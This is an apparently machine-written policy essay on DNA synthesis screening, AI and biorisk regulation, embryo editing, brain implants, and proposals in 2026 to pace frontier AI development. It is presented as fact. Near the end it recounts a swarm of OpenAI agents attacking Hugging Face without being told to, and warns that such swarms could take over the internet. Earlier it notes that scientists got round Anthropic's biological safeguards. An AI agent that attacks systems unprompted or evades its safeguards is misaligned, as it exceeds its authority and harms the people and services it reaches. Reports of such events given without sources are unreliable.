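The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Laboratories that receive federal money for life sciences will have to buy from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers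 are and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop machines that print DNA will have to block any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy works through funding, so a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. A private company that takes no federal money has no duty to use a certified supplier, and a supplier with only private customers doesn't have to screen. Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would address this gap, but if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

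The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA manufacturers have a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one, because those that screen have to compete with firms that skip the expense.

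Screening in the UK is voluntary too, under guidance from 2024. In August 2026, ministers were considering a binding law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, which would become binding only if the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread abroad through trade, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for small firms that sell only at home. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting the subject on the agenda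 of the two countries' AI talks.

Screening can be useful without being complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would stop it 72% of the time. Even with a 28% failure rate, each attempt would carry a serious risk of a police visit if suppliers also reported suspicious orders and buyers couldn't tell which suppliers were lax. One of the goals is therefore to keep the identities of weak suppliers uncertain.

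A separate American policy covers the experiments themselves. Since July 2026, the government has restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on what an experiment could lead to. The policy also covers plans to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Purely computational work remains allowed unless it involves a "country of concern" or a similar entity.

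### AI models and biological risk

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding binding rules on AI and biological weapons. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce such risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which requires every signatory to examine risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

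Specialised biology models can fall outside these duties. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is

calculations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training units)

The largest version of Evo 2, the genome model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. That implies about 2.2 × 10^24 calculations in training, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. It is also doubtful whether a model that handles only DNA counts as general-purpose. Computing power is a sensible way to identify the most capable chatbots, but it is a poor guide to whether a small model trained on pathogens would be dangerous.

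California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027. Both states mainly require companies to disclose their precautions, and neither licenses models.

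The United States has no broad federal AI law. In June 2026, President Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Companies can apply these promises to biological risk, but no court can enforce them.

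The new DNA policy does little to fill this gap because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, its duties fall on suppliers and their customers and not necessarily on the developers of biological design tools. The Service also describes a case from September 2026 that shows how hard voluntary limits are to maintain. Anthropic reported that working scientists had got round its models' biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. The company did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

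### Implants and brain data

Most rich countries already have a strong regulator for brain implants. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test one in people, and later must show reasonable evidence that the device is safe and works for its intended use. The legal definition of a device includes anything meant to affect "any function of the body", so an implant sold to make healthy people more intelligent would need approval too.

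The rules are weaker after a device is approved, because American doctors may generally use it for purposes the FDA never assessed. If the FDA approved an implant for people with ALS, a surgeon could probably put it into a healthy volunteer, although the manufacturer couldn't advertise it for that use. The volunteer's main protection would be malpractice law and the surgeon's own caution.

European device law directly regulates one small part of enhancement, headsets that stimulate the brain through the skull. It covers them even if the seller claims no medical purpose, and it puts them in the highest risk class. No one has to decide whether a buyer is ill, because the headset carries the same risk either way.

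Rules on brain data are newer and patchier. Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect in 2024. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protection of mental privacy and advises against non-therapeutic use by children, but governments don't have to follow it.

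### One company, two countries

Suppose a private American company with no federal funding uses a commercial AI model to design a gene editor for the mutation that causes Huntington's disease. It tests the editor on donated embryos in New York, then offers pregnancies from edited embryos in a country with no law on the practice.

| Step | Rule that applies | Who enforces it | What no rule covers |
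|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs the editor | Duties on the model's developer to assess catastrophic risks | European Commission; California's attorney general | The company's use of the model |
| Company orders DNA | The supplier's own screening; federal policy only for buyers with federal funding | The supplier | Private orders from suppliers that don't screen |
| Tests on embryos in New York | State licensing of embryo storage; donors' consent | New York's health department; courts | Whether the editing research itself should go ahead |
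| Editor or embryos go abroad | Possibly the FDA's rules on exporting unapproved products | FDA | A design sent as a computer file |
| Clinic starts a pregnancy | General medical law | The local health ministry, if it acts | The editing |
| Child grows up | Ordinary health care and child protection | Authorities where the family lives | Long-term study of the child |

Having no rule at the design stage is mostly reasonable. A gene editor for Huntington's disease is not a weapon, and the same design might be useful in treating adults. A supplier that screened the DNA order would be right to approve it.

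The embryo tests resemble work already under way at the New York laboratory of Origin Genomics, which NPR visited and which stores donated embryos. One couple who donated three affected embryos had also invested in the company. Nothing suggests that anyone pressed them to donate, but a public regulator would at least want to examine such an arrangement. The company can choose its own ethics advisers in New York, whereas in the UK it would need a licence before editing any embryos.

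The move abroad has a precedent. In 2015, a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, and his colleagues put the nucleus of a patient's egg into a donor's egg so that her child wouldn't inherit a fatal disease carried in the DNA of her mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. They made the embryo in New York and transferred it in Mexico, where Zhang said "there are no rules". A boy was born in 2016. In 2017, when he was more than a year old, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure. If the company in our example sent only the editor's sequence abroad and had a laboratory there make the editor, American officials would have even less to act on.

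The clinic's doctors would risk prison if it were in London or, from July 2027, in Tokyo. In a country without such a law, a ministry could still withdraw the clinic's licence or hurriedly ban the procedure, but it would first have to find out about the procedure, which the clinic would have no duty to announce.

Once the parents took their baby home, no agency would have to study the child's health. Families who had used a clinic abroad also might not tell their doctor, so researchers could miss rare harms.

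### What falls between the rules

Nearly every rule in the example would apply in the same way if the company were editing hundreds of variants to raise intelligence. Bans on edited pregnancies and the FDA's rider apply whatever the purpose of the edit, and the country without a law wouldn't stop either use. This will become a problem if governments ever permit editing for serious disease, because they would then need to decide what else to allow.

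Article 13's reference to recognised disorders is a reasonable start, but "preventive" can be read broadly. An edit that lowers cholesterol far below the usual range prevents heart disease, but it also gives a healthy child a trait that almost nobody has naturally. A company might present a small rise in IQ as protection against dementia. A more workable test might depend on what the child would lose if the procedure failed. By that test, editing an embryo with Tay-Sachs, which usually kills in early childhood, could justify much more risk than editing a healthy one. Regulators already weigh benefits against risks in this way, and they could do so without agreeing on a definition of enhancement.

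A more urgent problem is that patients and companies may go abroad to avoid the rules. R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will come next. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University raised the same concern about Japan's new law and called for international coordination. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* suggests that startups might campaign to end the American rider or take their services to countries with looser laws. A ban at home makes moving abroad more attractive, but that is a poor argument for allowing a procedure nobody has shown to be safe.

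DNA orders can also move abroad, with worse consequences. An edited pregnancy in a permissive country mainly endangers one child, but a careless DNA supplier could contribute to a worldwide disaster. International agreement therefore matters more for screening DNA orders than for embryo editing. It is probably also easier to reach, because governments disagree about the moral status of embryos but all want to prevent terrorists from starting a pandemic.

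No institution has the job of tracking how AI and biology's other tools change each other's risks. In our example, the AI developer might notice the design work, the supplier would see the order, and the New York health department might know about the embryos. None of them would have to tell the others, and a flagged DNA order would reach the FBI only if it looked like a possible weapon. The moratorium the gene therapy societies want would end in 2035 if it had begun when they proposed it. If AI made editing cheap enough for an ordinary fertility clinic by 2030, nobody would be responsible for noticing and telling lawmakers.

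### Closing the gaps

The easiest gap to close is in DNA screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of desktop DNA synthesizers, whoever their customers are. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening software, including on sequences designed with AI. A permanent law would be harder for the next president to undo than the current policy.

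Congress could replace the yearly rider on embryos with a standing law that keeps the ban on pregnancies but lets the FDA meet companies and tell them what safety evidence it would want. Supporters of the rider will object that such talks are the first step towards approval, and they may be right. But under the present system, companies decide what counts as enough evidence, and a dispute over an unrelated budget item could end the ban by accident.

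Countries could also apply their laws to what their companies do abroad. In 2024, Italy made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate mother in another country. A similar law on embryo editing would be more humane, and probably easier to enforce, if it applied to executives and doctors instead of parents. Parents who fear prosecution will hide their child's history, which doctors need. A confidential international registry of children born from edited embryos, including those conceived illegally, would help doctors get this information.

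For AI, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments require frontier developers to test for biological and other catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a public agency. That would add federal enforcement to the regulation California and New York have begun. The proposal would not cover small specialised models, so regulators would also need a threshold for biology models based on their training data and capabilities. Such a rule should be narrow, because thousands of harmless academic models also work with DNA and protein sequences.

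A single regulator for AI and engineered biology would only partly solve the problem of rules that fit together badly. It could follow our imaginary company from the first design to the last embryo test in New York, but it would have no power over the clinic abroad, where the most serious step takes place. It would also need experts on software security, embryology, brain surgery and pathogens, whose work has little in common, and its leaders would be tempted to neglect whichever subject was out of the news.

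The politics of a single agency would be worse. DNA screening currently has support from both American parties and from industry, which Hopkins describes as a rare convergence, but embryo research divides the country along much the same lines as abortion. Any dispute about embryos could hold up the agency's budget for preventing pandemics. Hopkins also warns that the companies a regulator supervises may come to control it, and they would have more to gain from controlling an agency that oversees several industries.

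A small joint office would avoid most of this. It would issue no licences and take no decisions away from the FDA, NIST or the AI regulators. Its staff would have the right to see what those agencies know. They would run exercises like the case above and report publicly each year on where one technology had weakened the rules for another. The US Congress could build on S. 4363, a bill on the next national biodefence assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service, that assessment could examine engineered biology and ways to modernise the laws on it. An office with no power except to publish is easy to ignore, and companies would resist sharing commercial secrets with it. But it could begin work within a year or so, while a combined regulator would probably spend its first few years reorganising.

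## Should either technology be slowed, and which should come first?

Slowing the development of the most capable AI by a year or two looks worthwhile on most estimates of its dangers, because a short wait does little harm and gives safety researchers time they could use. It is much harder to say whether people should wait several decades for enhanced children to grow up. That depends on how dangerous the wait would be and how much it would reduce the danger from AI, and nobody has a good estimate of either. There is less reason to slow enhancement deliberately, because its results already take a generation to appear. The main exception is starting pregnancies with edited embryos, which nobody has shown to be safe.

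### Giving up some research

Joy's call for relinquishment in Wired (2000) rested on the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States gave up without waiting for other countries to do the same. A 1972 treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, later made the ban international. Joy explained that such weapons take an enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so a country that develops them also makes them available to its enemies. Large AI models are similar in that training one is very expensive, but a thief can copy it for almost nothing.

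The Biological Weapons Convention also shows how hard a ban can be to check. It provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy expected bans in genetics and robotics to be even harder to check, because companies do most of the work and forbidden research can look much like legitimate research. He thought firms would need new protection for their trade secrets before they accepted inspection, and scientists would need the courage to report colleagues.

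Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that abandoning whole fields would harm people with cancer and other diseases. He also thought bans would push research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, including a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

The argument that restrictions would drive research underground is stronger for biology than for AI, because a small laboratory is much easier to hide than a large data centre.

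Kurzweil found computer viruses reassuring because he thought the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers. He expected societies to fight deadly self-copying threats much harder than they fought computer viruses. Governments fought Covid hard, but the World Health Organization still estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the pandemic's first two years. No one can repair human bodies overnight the way a software company can send a fix to all its users.

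### Time to adapt

Bess wants to postpone both human-level AI and radical changes to human biology. Earlier upheavals, such as the move from hunting to farming, took centuries or longer, so people had time to develop new values and habits. He expects this one to take four or five decades, or a century at most. Even if both technologies worked perfectly, with no hostile AI or unsafe enhancements, he argues that they could disrupt work and politics faster than people could respond.

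He doesn't say how anyone would know that society was ready. People also adapt to a technology largely by living with it, so they may learn little before it arrives. A slow introduction would serve his purpose better than postponement. Enhancement would almost certainly be introduced slowly, since the first enhanced children would grow up among far more unenhanced people. An AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a day, so a slow introduction of AI would have to be deliberate.

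### Choosing an order

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a more selective policy called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The policy is easy to apply to pandemics, because good masks help defenders and are of little use to attackers. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that the order of inventions matters too. His example is a missile shield, whose effect depends on whether it arrives before or after many countries have long-range missiles.

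Enhancement is harder to classify as protective or dangerous. Nielsen warns that brain implants and greater intelligence might help people resist a hostile AI but could also give them new ways to do harm. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares call for halting AI development first, then pursuing enhancement before superintelligence. One argument for putting enhancement first is that its mistakes would unfold slowly, while a superintelligence might not leave time to stop. If the first hundred enhanced children had serious problems, for example, clinics could stop before there were a thousand.

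There is also a good argument for the opposite order. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom preferred that superintelligence arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't make superintelligence safe. The same reasoning applies to engineered pathogens.

*A Path to Human Autonomy* proposes a cautious version of putting AI first. Governments would keep AI as an obedient tool and use it to police dangerous research, while it also sped up work on implants and gene editing. The essay estimates that even nationalising the leading AI companies would delay progress by only two or three years. If that is right, AI cannot be delayed long enough for a generation of enhanced children to grow up. But the proposal requires a government that can hold enormous power without abusing it, and the essay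 expresses doubt that one exists.

### Two kinds of risk

Bostrom's book also distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *state risk* grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals. A *step risk* comes with a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and ends when the transition is complete. Going faster reduces state risk but may not reduce step risk. Bostrom compares the step to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

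If waiting carries a yearly risk *h*, the wait lasts *t* years, and the AI transition then carries a risk *r*, the total is

total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that each year of waiting has a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe. Waiting 50 years then costs about 5%. If people use the time to cut the risk of the AI transition to 15%, the total is about 19%, slightly better than going ahead at once. Small changes in these invented numbers reverse the answer:

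| Yearly risk while waiting | Risk of the AI transition after 50 years | Total risk | Better than 20% now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15% | 19.1% | yes, barely |
| 0.1% | 16% | 20.1% | no, barely |
| 0.15% | 15% | 21.1% | no |
| 0.05% | 15% | 17.1% | yes |
| 0.1% | 10% | 14.4% | yes |

With a final AI risk of 15%, waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk stays below about 0.12%, and nobody can estimate the yearly risk that precisely.

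A two-year delay is much easier to justify than a fifty-year one. If waiting carries a 0.1% risk each year, two years add about 0.2%, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk from 20% to anything below 19.8%. Even if waiting were ten times as dangerous, the AI risk would only have to fall to 18.4%. Researchers would probably also learn more in the first two years of a delay than in the last two years of a fifty-year one.

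Under the formula, policy on biology affects the case for slowing AI. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues used how long humans have survived to estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. A yearly risk of 0.1% would therefore come almost entirely from human activity, including engineered pandemics. If better defences halved that risk, a long wait for safer AI would look clearly worthwhile instead of marginal.

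### What inspectors can see

Governments can slow only what they can observe, and the places where people do this work differ greatly:

| | Large data centres | Fertility clinics | Small laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs | buildings, power lines, chip purchases | premises, licensed staff, patients | few |
| Best point of control | a handful of chipmakers | embryologists and the transfer of embryos | suppliers of synthetic DNA |
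| What stays hidden | new algorithms, and what the chips are computing | whether anyone edited an embryo | most of the work |
| Harm from one missed violation | possibly worldwide | mainly one family | possibly worldwide |

AI training is probably the easiest of these to slow, at least while it needs so many chips. *A Path to Human Autonomy* objects that a pause on large training runs would lead researchers to look for better algorithms, so the first run after the pause might be far more powerful. The danger is real, but testing new algorithms also takes a lot of computing power. A limit on a company's total computing would therefore slow both training and algorithm research, whereas a limit on only the largest runs might not.

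Small laboratories are the hardest to monitor and could do great harm. Screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks both help.

### Edited births since 2018

The restraint on edited births has held surprisingly well. He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, and nobody has confirmed another edited birth since. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy.

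This record doesn't prove that inspection works. A journalist exposed He Jiankui's project only after his patients had become pregnant, and several foreign scientists who had known of his plans had not raised the alarm publicly. There was also little demand for editing, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos, and no country lost anything by waiting. An edit that reliably made children much more intelligent would be a far harder test of inspection.

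Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* similarly contrasts AI companies with the biologists who agreed on precautions for new DNA technologies at the 1975 Asilomar conference. It argues that the companies' position is much more like Boeing's. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

### The AI pauses of 2026

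In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It said the world did not yet have the tools to control the pace of automated AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Amodei (2026) took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

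He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought "an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The delays so far have been much shorter. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and has released new models since. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. *A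 six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continue, and that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company published the news eleven days after its shares began trading. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

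Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and can do nothing useful during the wait. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 33% to 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models.

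### Rivals and governments

Sam Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace itself, and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies were more likely to withhold new abilities from the public than to slow their research. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse but wouldn't slow companies' internal use of AI to improve AI.

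NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman went further on 30 November, calling for limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people. He said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow". On that principle, human enhancement would help determine how intelligent AI is allowed to become. Embryo selection would raise the limit very little, though, so Altman may have been thinking of people who become more capable by using AI tools.

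OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *P*(next word))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure is hard to fake if the test text is new, but it is a poor way to compare machines with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues found that even fairly small language models predict the next word better than people do.

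Governments have been less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected the September proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but doesn't commit either to slowing down.

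In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines an American law that includes mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

### How long could America wait?

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

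ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

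Anthropic's six weeks are about a fifth of the current American lead over China. The year or two Amodei wants is longer than the entire lead, so his goal depends on China slowing down as well, either by agreement or because it has less American work to follow. The estimates of the lead also describe Chinese companies that have had American work to copy. If China had to innovate alone for several years, it might get better at innovating.

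The disagreement also affects how people judge Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company encourages rivals to copy its safety practices but also draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence. That may be a fair exchange if Anthropic's safety standards are nearly good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate.

### Facts and values

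Amodei and Lifland would mostly agree if they accepted the same evidence about how many years alignment needs and how much of that time America could safely take. Kurzweil's claim that bans drive research underground is also factual, but bans may affect pathogen research and data centres differently.

People who accepted the same numbers could still disagree about whether to wait. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The 50-year wait in the first row of the risk table would mean 300 million more. It would also lower the total risk by about 0.85 percentage points, which would save roughly 70 million lives in expectation in a world of 8 billion. Someone who counts only those lives should reject the wait, but someone who also counts the many generations that could follow should accept it. Both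 should accept a two-year delay that cut the AI risk from 20% to 19%, because it would save nearly 70 million lives in expectation and lose 12 million.

People also disagree about who may impose risks on whom. Bess expects libertarians to claim a right to alter their own bodies, and that claim is strongest for an adult who wants a drug or an implant. It is weaker for parents choosing an embryo's genes, and weaker still for an AI company whose mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who puts freedom first could therefore consistently oppose restrictions on adult enhancement and support a halt to developing superintelligence.

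Joy and Kurzweil disagree most about what is worth preserving. Joy thought that people who moved their minds into machines would probably lose their humanity, and he questioned whether near-immortality was a good goal. Kurzweil would still count them as human. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Joy and Kurzweil could both agree with that and still disagree about whether a mind merged with a machine counts as human.
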